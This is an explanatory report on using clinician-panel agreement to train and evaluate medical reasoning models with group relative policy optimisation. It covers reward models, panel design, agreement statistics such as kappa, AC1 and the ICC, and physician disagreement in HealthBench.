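# Clinician-panel agreement as a reward and a test for medical reasoning models trained with group relative policy optimisation

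## What it means to train and test a medical model on clinicians' agreement

Medical language models are AI systems that answer questions about symptoms, diagnoses and treatment in ordinary prose. Their developers need a way to judge these answers, both during training and once the model is finished. For many questions they rely on a clinician panel, a small group of doctors or other clinicians (often two to five) who read and judge the answers. When members disagree, the developers combine their judgements into a single verdict, the panel consensus, by majority vote, averaging or discussion. Training can then push a model towards answers the panel would approve, and testing can measure how often it gives them.

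Most recent medical models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The usual way to train them is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A model trained this way may learn to satisfy its panel of clinicians very well, but that would not show that it is right about the patient.

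### Imitation, preference and reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A model trained this way is called a policy because it acts as a rule for producing an answer to any question.

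The obvious source of reward is a person who marks every answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged that "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead they showed people two short clips of a system's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict the choices. Such a network is a reward model, and each pair of options with the recorded choice is a preference pair. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the reward model's scores for two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

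$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predictions match people's choices.

*ProMedical*, a 2026 paper on criteria for medical answers, compares pairwise comparisons with marks on a scale of one to five. It finds marks unreliable because annotators calibrate them differently. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid that problem, but they don't record how much better the preferred answer is or why. A clinician who rejects an answer for omitting a dangerous drug interaction leaves the same record as one who rejects it for clumsy prose.

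Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines these pieces. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for fine-tuning and then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to score higher on that reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. If cardiologists replaced the contractors, the model would still be fitted to the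 stated preferences of a specific group.

Some questions need no human judge during training because a program can check the answer, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. In medicine the nearest equivalent is the multiple-choice examination. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, built the accuracy part of their reward this way, giving 1 for the correct option and 0 for any other. This reward is consistent and needs no human annotation, but it covers only the chosen option. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, also trained on multiple-choice questions and warned that a model can reach the right option through wrong reasoning.

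Medical developers trained models on human feedback first and on answer keys later. Christiano and colleagues had used human feedback in Atari games and simulated robotics, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general-purpose assistants. *Zhongjing* (2023), a Chinese medical model, was trained the same way, with expert feedback, a reward model and PPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a mathematics model without the additional network, about as large as the policy, that PPO uses to estimate how well an answer should score. They used the average score of a group of answers instead. Their scores came from a trained reward model, and they noted that comparison within a group suits reward models, which also learn from comparisons. After the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, attention moved to rule-based rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking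 Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Medical versions appeared within months, including *MedVLM-R1* (2025) for radiology questions and *Med-R1* (2025) for eight types of medical imaging. Human preference returned in the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), which describes GRPO training with a reward model built partly on annotators' preference labels. In 2026 several teams involved clinicians in designing the reward itself. GRPO is still used that year in *Lingdan-V2* (2026), a model for traditional Chinese medicine trained with groups of eight answers.

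### Why developers turn to clinicians

The best models now get almost the same scores on medical examinations. MedQA, a widely used test set, draws its questions from professional licensing examinations. In September 2026 the company OpenEvidence reported that its model Darwin had answered all 660 questions in its MedQA test correctly. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) describes this as the first perfect score. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the scores of the general-purpose models in the same comparison as 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the lowest-scoring of the four models missed six questions.

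Even these scores may overstate the models' ability, because examination questions circulate widely and can end up in training data. Spichak (2026) reported in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that OpenEvidence's co-founder, Daniel Nadler, made that complaint about a study that had used MedQA and another benchmark, HealthBench. TechTarget reported that Darwin also outscored the other three models on MedXpertQA, a harder examination with 4,460 expert-level questions.

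A harder examination would not solve the larger problem that clinical work seldom comes with lettered options. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) write in *CLR-voyance* that examination scores only loosely predict clinical performance. Their example is a hospital patient whose dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic, may need to change because of poor kidney function. A right-or-wrong checker built for examination questions cannot grade open-ended management of this kind, where, as they put it, "almost every plausible action looks reasonable". Even when a case has a definite final answer, rewarding only the last step can reinforce a policy whose way of getting there would fail if the case changed slightly (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, 2026).

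Tests of medical models have begun to rely on clinicians' judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network, gives each model 1,100 real clinical cases and scores the answers for patient harm using roughly 13,000 physician annotations. Training has moved in the same direction, but often with a substitute for the clinician. When there is no answer key, developers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that marks or compares other models' answers. Someone then has to check whether the judge marks answers as a clinician would.

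### Where the panel enters

Clinicians can't feasibly score every answer that the policy writes during training, although that would be the most direct use of a panel. Gu and colleagues trained a small model on about 5,000 questions, with five answers per question on each of twenty passes, or about half a million answers in total. At two minutes per answer, one clinician would need more than 16,000 hours to mark them all, which is about eight years of full-time work.

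Clinicians therefore mostly contribute to published GRPO systems in three other ways. They can define the criteria that a reward model or LLM judge applies, sometimes as a rubric, which is a list of often weighted points for marking an answer. They can check the reward model by judging a sample of answers themselves and comparing their verdicts with the model's. They can also judge the finished model's answers, preferably without knowing which system wrote each one.

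In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), five psychiatrists set the criteria, and three clinicians compared 521 pairs of answers. The study used these comparisons both to check the reward model and to judge the final model. No psychiatrist marked individual answers while the policy was training. Nagar and colleagues asked four physicians to curate rubrics, grade answers against them and state blinded preferences between models. In other projects, clinicians evaluate only the finished model. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), for example, they preferred the fine-tuned model to the GRPO model, although the GRPO model had scored best on automatic measures.

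Preference labels like those QuarkMed's developers collected fall between direct scoring and these uses. People judge individual answers, but only a sample of them, and a reward model trained on those judgements scores everything else the policy writes.

These arrangements give clinicians very different amounts of influence over the model, although a developer could describe any of them as clinician validation. Clinicians who only judge the finished model do not affect what it learns. Writing the criteria gives them a large but indirect influence, because a reward model or LLM judge applies those criteria and may apply them differently than the clinicians intended.

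### Four relations called agreement

The results of all these uses are called "agreement", but the word covers four relations, and some can hold when others don't, as the following invented case shows.

A 70-year-old man takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks what he can take every day for an arthritic knee. Answer A recommends paracetamol at the full daily dose and tells him that nothing else needs to change. Answer B recommends the same but adds a blood test of his clotting within a week. B is the better advice, because regular full-dose paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin and raise the risk of bleeding. Three clinicians compare the answers independently. Two choose A because they find the extra test fussy, and one chooses B, so A becomes the panel consensus. A reward model trained on many such verdicts scores A above B. After GRPO training against that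 reward model, the policy recommends paracetamol to the man and leaves out the test.

| Relation | What it compares | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among clinicians | The independent judgements of panel members | One of the three possible pairs of clinicians agrees |
| Agreement of the reward model or LLM judge with the panel | Its ranking and the panel consensus | Full agreement: both put A first |
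| Agreement of the trained model with the panel | The model's own answer and the panel consensus | Full agreement: the model gives the advice in A |
| Agreement of the panel with what is clinically correct | The panel consensus and the right action for this patient | No agreement: the patient needs the test |

The reward model and the policy both get full marks for reproducing the panel's mistake. If the reward model had scored B higher, a validation study would have counted that as an error. If the third clinician had also chosen A, the panel would have been unanimous, but the man would have been no safer. Voting does not remove shared errors, which are mistakes that panel members tend to make together.

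Ouyang and colleagues report figures that correspond roughly to the first three rows, though they used contractors instead of clinicians and individual choices instead of a consensus. Their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose choices they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time. Labellers preferred the largest trained model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. These numbers don't measure truth, which the team estimated with separate tests, including a public set of questions called TruthfulQA.

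*Med-RewardBench* (2025) measures how often judge models select the answer that three medical experts preferred, with a majority vote to settle uncertain cases. The experts were registered general practitioners with four to five years of experience. A high score is good evidence that a judge model can stand in for those three doctors, but much weaker evidence about whether a specialist would have chosen the same answer or whether the patient would have done well on it. To learn that, a developer needs a standard from outside the panel, such as a laboratory result, a clinical trial or the later course of the illness. No such standard is available for much open-ended advice, which is usually why the developer convened a panel.

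## Choosing a panel, collecting its judgements and measuring agreement

Different panels can give different verdicts on the same answers, and so can the same clinicians if the developer asks the question differently. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who judged the answers, what they recorded and how the developer combined their judgements.

### Who judges, and how many

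Specialists are the natural choice for judging specialised answers. Liu and colleagues asked two specialists in reproductive medicine to judge infertility treatment plans, which most general practitioners never draw up. But Geijer, Båth and Wessman (*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, 2025) suggest including raters with different levels of experience, because they represent the general population of raters better than experts alone. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, 2026) recruited three psychiatrists who differed in subspecialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treated. A mixed panel will probably agree less than a uniform one, but its agreement is better evidence that other clinicians would agree too.

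A rater's connection to the project also matters. Both of Liu and colleagues' reviewers co-wrote the paper, so readers have to rely on the blinding to rule out favouritism.

A developer needs at least two clinicians to measure agreement, but any disagreement between two is a tie. Three can settle any yes-or-no question by majority. Larger panels give steadier verdicts but take more clinician time, since each extra member has to read every answer.

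Some projects avoid this by rotating their raters. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, with a median of two physicians per case and a maximum of five. Because raters differ in strictness, a low mark may then reflect a strict physician rather than a weak answer. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain that agreement statistics can adjust for each rater's habits only if the same raters judge every case.

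### What the clinicians record

Pairwise choices largely avoid differences in how raters use a scale, but they do not show whether either answer is acceptable, since a clinician forced to choose will pick one even when both are dangerous.

Ranking several answers produces more comparisons than choosing between two, for the same amount of reading. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise preferences, and ranking nine, the most that Ouyang and colleagues asked of their contractors, gives 36. The middle places in a long ranking are probably less reliable than the top and bottom, and the best of nine answers may still be bad.

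A Likert score rates each answer by itself on a short ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5, and a clinician can give separate scores for reasoning, accuracy and feasibility. The scores often bunch together. In Liu and colleagues' study, 62.3% were 4 and fewer than 0.3% were 1 or 2, so almost all the scores fell on three of the five points. Written descriptions of each point can help, as can practice. Jafari and colleagues used both, with a 90-minute session in which the psychiatrists scored practice answers and discussed their differences before working alone. The steps on the scale may also be unequal, since the gap between 2 and 3 can matter more clinically than the gap between 4 and 5. Geijer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the median or the most common score instead of the mean, although many studies report means.

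With a rubric, the clinician marks each criterion as met or not met, as HealthBench's physicians did. Because each criterion is narrow, a developer can see exactly where two clinicians disagree, and an LLM judge can later apply the same criteria. However, an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the answer's score.

Liu and colleagues combined three formats in one study: Likert scores for three qualities, a yes-or-no mark for hallucination (irrelevant or wrong information in the reasoning) and a choice of the best of three responses.

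### Blinding, reference answers and ties

Blinding hides from the raters which system wrote each answer. The order of the answers should also be random. Otherwise, a rater who tends to favour the first answer would favour the same model throughout. Even with both precautions, a clinician may recognise a source by its style. In Liu and colleagues' study, one of the three responses was the plan the patient's own doctors had recorded. To make it look like the others, the team had ChatGPT-4o write reasoning for it, which two specialists checked and edited. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may still have recognised it.

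Developers must also decide whether raters see a reference answer. A reference speeds up the work and can remind a clinician of something, such as a drug interaction. It also pulls raters towards the same solution, so they may agree with one another mainly because they all agree with the reference, and they may mark down a sound alternative. Liu and colleagues' reviewers saw the doctors' plan only as an unlabelled candidate and chose it as best in 22.6% of cases. Many of their verdicts might have been different if the plan had been labelled as the correct answer.

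Two answers are sometimes equally good. A developer who forbids ties gets a choice in every case, but some of those choices are arbitrary. If the developer allows ties, how they are counted can change the result considerably. Suppose clinicians compare 100 pairs, prefer model A in 40, prefer model B in 20 and call 40 ties. Model A's win rate is 40% if ties count as zero, 60% if each tie counts as half a win and 67% if the developer drops the ties. Liu and colleagues split the credit, giving each response 0.5 in a two-way tie and 0.33 in a three-way tie.

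### From separate judgements to one verdict

A majority vote is the simplest way to reach a panel consensus, and it suits choices and yes-or-no marks. It treats a two-to-one verdict exactly like a unanimous one, however, which discards information about how contested the answer was. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, keep that information by calculating the share of rater pairs that disagree. If $n$ physicians mark a criterion, and $n_{\text{pass}}$ say that the answer meets it while $n_{\text{fail}}$ say that it does not, the share is

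$$D = \frac{2\,n_{\text{pass}}\,n_{\text{fail}}}{n(n-1)}$$

A one-to-one split between two physicians gives 1.0, and a three-to-two split among five gives 0.6. The measure works for any number of raters, which is necessary for a benchmark with rotating physicians.

Averaging suits scores and preserves small differences that a vote would lose, but it can also produce a score that no panel member would give. Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists score how clearly each answer stated the limits of an AI system. In 163 of the 170 cases where one psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, another gave it a 2. Those two scores average 3, which neither psychiatrist gave.

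Of these methods, only discussion lets a clinician change the others' minds with a fact. In the warfarin case, the dissenting panel member could have explained why the patient needed a blood test. But a senior or confident colleague can also win the argument without being right, and after a discussion the judgements are no longer independent. Developers can get independent judgements and still benefit from discussion by collecting separate judgements first and discussing only the disputed ones. Liu and colleagues used discussion to settle how serious each hallucination was, with the reviewers still blinded to the model. Statistical methods, such as Dawid and Skene's, estimate each rater's error rates and give more weight to reliable raters.

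### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same judgement. Vanbelle and colleagues describe three ways to extend it to three or more raters: requiring all raters to agree, requiring a majority to agree, or averaging the agreement of every pair. A two-to-one split counts as 0 if agreement has to be unanimous, 1 if a majority is enough, and one-third if pairs are averaged. Three raters answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so their majority agreement is always 100%.

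Average agreement between pairs of raters can hide one unusual rater. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart rate recordings as normal or abnormal. On average, pairs of obstetricians agree on 73% of the recordings. One obstetrician calls 12 recordings abnormal, while the others each call between six and nine abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement rises to 88%.

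Some agreement happens by luck, and chance-corrected statistics try to remove it. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. To calculate $p_e$, imagine that each rater tosses a coin weighted to match their own pass rate. If rater A passes a share $p_A$ of the answers and rater B a share $p_B$, then

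$$p_e = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same failure as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa allows for the size of the disagreement:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

In this formula $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases that one rater scores $i$ and the other $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that disagreement. The usual quadratic penalty is $(i-j)^2$, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

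Two other statistics keep the formula for kappa but calculate chance agreement, $p_e$, differently. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that raters choose every category with equal probability, so $p_e$ is $1/k$ for $k$ categories. For yes-or-no judgements $p_e$ is 0.5, and PABAK equals $2p_o - 1$. Gwet's AC1 uses $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$ for yes-or-no judgements, where $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' pass rates. This term is largest when $\pi$ is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the raters' verdicts become one-sided. Cohen's chance term then grows towards 1, so the gap between AC1 and Cohen's kappa widens.

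### The kappa paradox

Suppose two clinicians each judge 100 answers as safe or unsafe, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares agreement statistics on 14 tables, including this one. The clinicians agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Each clinician passes 95% of the answers, so Cohen's chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about −0.05. The chance term for AC1 is $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$.

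| Statistic | Chance agreement | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | None | 0.90 | How often the two clinicians give the same verdict |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | −0.05 | Agreement beyond that of raters with the same pass rates who never read the answers |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.80 | Agreement beyond that of two fair coins |
| AC1 | 0.095 | 0.89 | Agreement beyond a chance level that falls as verdicts become one-sided |

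Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, which statisticians call a paradox. All four values are correct, but any one of them alone would mislead a reader.

The 0.90 is a fair estimate of how often a second clinician would repeat the first one's verdict, but it doesn't show that the two never failed the same answer. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend calculating agreement separately for each verdict, by dividing the number of answers that both raters gave that verdict by the average of the two raters' totals for it. In this example, agreement is 90/95 (0.95) on passes and 0/5 (zero) on fails. If the developer convened the panel to catch unsafe answers, agreement on fails is the important figure, and the negative kappa is a useful warning that it is low.

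Here, however, a few answers can change kappa greatly. If each clinician had also failed one of the disputed answers that the other had failed, agreement would have risen only to 92%, but kappa would have jumped to 0.29. Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Two clinicians who both passed 45 answers, both failed 45 and disagreed on ten would have the same 90% agreement but a kappa of 0.80. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the clinicians judge poorly or that the developer gave them few bad answers to find.

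PABAK avoids this instability only because it contains no information beyond percentage agreement. AC1 can be high even when raters judge at random. Two raters who each passed 95% of answers at random would on average get an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly more than the clinicians in the example. A high AC1 on one-sided data is therefore weak evidence that the raters can tell good answers from bad.

One-sided data are common in this field. HealthBench's physicians, for example, marked criteria as met 77% of the time. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear once one verdict accounts for more than 60% of cases, and the paper recommends AC1 for such data. Kappa can also mislead by being higher for raters who differ more in strictness. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two pairs of raters, with 60% agreement within each pair. Kappa is 0.13 for the pair who pass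 60% and 70% of cases, and 0.26 for the pair who pass 60% and 30%.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the two reviewers gave the same Likert score 41% of the time and came within one point of each other 93.7% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.05. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the kappa paradox, because the scores were bunched at the top of the scale, and rely more on a PABAK of 0.26 and an AC1 of 0.32. However, two people drawing scores at random from the published distribution would match exactly about 46% of the time and come within one point about 93% of the time. The reviewers did no better than that on either count, so the low kappa is not merely an artefact. Their scores show almost no shared view of which answers were better, perhaps because the answers were too alike or because the reviewers valued different things.

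### Labels for kappa

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

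These bands are conventions, and the boundary between "moderate" and "substantial" is not based on evidence about patients. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients who might have multiple sclerosis.

The labels also don't show how uncertain the estimates from small studies are. For two of the hypothetical obstetricians, Vanbelle and colleagues calculate a kappa of 0.69 from 20 recordings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.00. This kappa is labelled "substantial", but the interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". The bands are also unsuitable for other statistics. Geijer and colleagues consider them inappropriate for AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. Liu and colleagues applied them to both PABAK and AC1 and described the results as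 fair to moderate, although both results, 0.26 and 0.32, fall in the "fair" band.

### Scores and the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. In one common form it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

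where the three terms are the variance between answers, the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and everything left over. Like kappa, the ICC falls if the answers are all of similar quality, even when the raters have not become any less careful.

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, describe ten forms of the ICC with different assumptions. Geijer and colleagues reduce choosing a form to four questions: whether the same raters score everything, whether they represent a larger population of raters, whether the result describes one rater or the average of several, and whether raters must give the same scores or only put the answers in the same order.

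The last of these can change the result greatly. Suppose one clinician scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. The second clinician is always one point stricter, so the ICC for consistency, which leaves out the rater term, is 1.00, while the ICC for absolute agreement, which includes it, is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a higher value for consistency indicates a systematic difference between raters. A constant difference in strictness does little harm if the panel only compares answers to the same question, but it matters much more if a score of 4 is the threshold for calling an answer safe.

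### More raters or more cases

Averaging several clinicians' scores gives a more reliable result than one clinician's score, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much more. If a single rater has reliability $r$, the mean of $k$ raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Suppose the quality of the answers has a variance of 1, and each clinician's scores scatter around that quality with a variance of 4. A single clinician's reliability is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. Averaging three clinicians' scores divides the variance of the scatter by three, which raises the reliability to 1/(1 + 4/3), or 0.43. Ten clinicians give 1/(1 + 4/10), or 0.71, and reaching 0.80 would take 16.

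Jafari and colleagues' ICCs for the correctness of answers were 0.204 for one psychiatrist and 0.434 for the mean of three, which fits the formula closely. Both numbers describe the same scores, so a paper that gives only the larger one can make its clinicians seem twice as consistent as they are. The larger figure applies if a developer trains on the panel's average, and the smaller one if a single clinician will do the marking.

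The formula assumes that new raters resemble the existing ones and that their errors are independent, so it does not apply when raters share the same error. If most clinicians wrongly consider the blood test for the man on warfarin overcautious, a larger panel will reject it more consistently.

Adding cases narrows the margin of error around an overall result, such as a model's win rate or the panel's average agreement, and covers more kinds of patient. It does not make the verdict on any single answer more reliable. Jafari and colleagues had 360 answers, and across all their scales the single-rater ICC was 0.269 (95% confidence interval 0.245 to 0.293). The large number of scores made this estimate precise but did not raise the reliability itself, which was low.

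Whether to spend a fixed budget on more cases or more raters depends on the aim. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate how many cases a study needs to estimate average agreement of about 0.80 with a confidence interval no wider than 0.10, if 35% of cases are abnormal. Three raters need 144 cases (432 judgements) and eight raters need 95 (760 judgements), so adding cases rather than raters takes fewer judgements to measure average agreement. A developer who wants a trustworthy label for each answer, such as for training a reward model, has more reason to add raters. Finding out what clinicians outside the panel would say also requires more raters, because even 10,000 cases would only show what the same three people think.

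### What a report of agreement needs to contain

A report on a clinician panel should state how many clinicians took part, their specialties and experience, whether they had a stake in the result and whether the same people judged every case. It should also include the exact question and scale, how the developer chose the cases, whether raters were blinded, saw a reference answer or could declare a tie, and the rule for pooling judgements. Any agreement figures should use the judgements clinicians made before discussing them.

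The most useful thing to report is the full table of counts for each pair of raters, or at least the distribution of each rater's scores. From the table, a reader can calculate percentage agreement, kappa, PABAK and AC1, and see whether the clinicians ever agreed that an answer was bad. A reader can't reconstruct the table from a coefficient alone. Geijer and colleagues advise reporting two or more statistics, which should support the same conclusion. When they don't, the table usually shows why. Each statistic needs a confidence interval and enough detail to reproduce it, including the weights for a weighted kappa and the form of an ICC.

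The University of York's teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that how much agreement is enough depends on what the judgements are for. A developer comparing two models over hundreds of cases can tolerate unreliable individual verdicts, because random errors largely cancel out. If the panel's job is to identify dangerous answers, the developer has to report how often panel members agree on those answers in particular, and the test set has to include enough of them to measure this.

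## How far clinicians agree about AI answers, and why they differ

Two physicians who check the same AI answer against the same criterion disagree in more than a fifth of cases, according to HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. On some questions, three psychiatrists who scored answers about mental health agreed no better than chance. A developer who wants to use the average of such judgements as a reward needs to know why the clinicians differed, because averaging reduces random error but cannot resolve disagreement about what makes a good answer.

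### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for marking models' answers to them. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a comparable Chinese benchmark, HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose marks for harmful content. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. OpenAI says that two or more physicians validated this part of the benchmark. Physicians who agree that a criterion matters can still disagree about whether a particular answer meets it.

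OpenAI uses the language model GPT-4.1 to apply the criteria. To check its marking, the company had physicians mark answers against the consensus criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is above OpenAI's range. That range probably refers to a different statistic, macro F1, on which physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. For two raters, macro F1 averages their agreement on "met" verdicts and their agreement on "not met" verdicts.

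Physicians agree much more often that an answer meets a criterion than that it fails one. If every case had two graders, the 77% share of "met" verdicts and the 22.5% disagreement rate would mean that both said "met" in about 66% of cases and both said "not met" in about 12%. A second physician would then confirm a "met" verdict 85% of the time but a "not met" verdict only 51% of the time, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.36.

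Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on borderline ones. Their figures support this better for the good answers than for the bad ones. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where nearly all verdicts were "met", but on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half were.

The agreement figures above all come from the original HealthBench, which is still in use. OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on it. But the benchmark no longer separates the best models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), which describes an index of medical benchmarks, tested eight models on it, dropped it for that reason and kept a newer version, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases in which clinicians ask professional questions. Physicians were deliberately trying to make models fail in about a third of these cases (Hicks,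 Trofimov and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI also uses physicians' judgements well beyond the benchmark. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers and that their feedback becomes rubrics.

### What lies behind the 22.5%

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a simple statistical model to the physicians' verdicts:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

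Here $y$ is 1 if a physician marked the criterion as met and 0 if not, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $a$ is how lenient that physician is in general, $b$ is how easily answers meet that criterion, and $e$ is everything else.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

How lenient physicians are in general has very little effect on how often they disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters more, accounting for 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, but mainly because answers pass some criteria more often than others.

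Part of the large remainder comes from real differences between answers rather than disagreement among physicians. If one answer tells a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance and another tells him to rest, physicians will agree in marking the two differently. The model has no term for the individual case, so this variation ends up in $e$. So do the reactions of particular physicians to particular cases, as when a cardiologist worries about a symptom that a family doctor would only watch, and chance, since a tired physician might give a different verdict the next morning. Borgohain and Mariathas call the individual reactions "pattern noise" and the chance "occasion noise", and they describe the whole remainder as the sum of the two, which leaves out the real differences between answers.

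The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For two yes-or-no verdicts on the same case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% of it comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case and about 40% from differences between cases. The criterion accounts for at most 16 of those 40 percentage points. That leaves more than 20 points, which must come from differences between answers that physicians judged in the same way.

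No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate individual reactions from chance. Repeat judgements would show how often physicians reverse their own verdicts by chance and how often they hold stable views that their colleagues do not share. Also, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement is a one-to-one tie, which could mean either that one physician has an unusual view or that the profession is evenly divided.

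Borgohain and Mariathas also found little that predicts which cases will divide physicians. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their rate of disagreement. Physicians did not disagree less within their own specialty either, but this test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked. Predictions based on features such as word count were only slightly better than guessing (0.58, where guessing scores 0.5), and predictions based on numerical representations of the full text were no better than guessing (0.485). Developers therefore could not use these methods to pick out contested cases in advance and send only those to a larger panel.

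### Missing facts and medical ambiguity

One feature did make a clear difference. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately tagged the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Rate of disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
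| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

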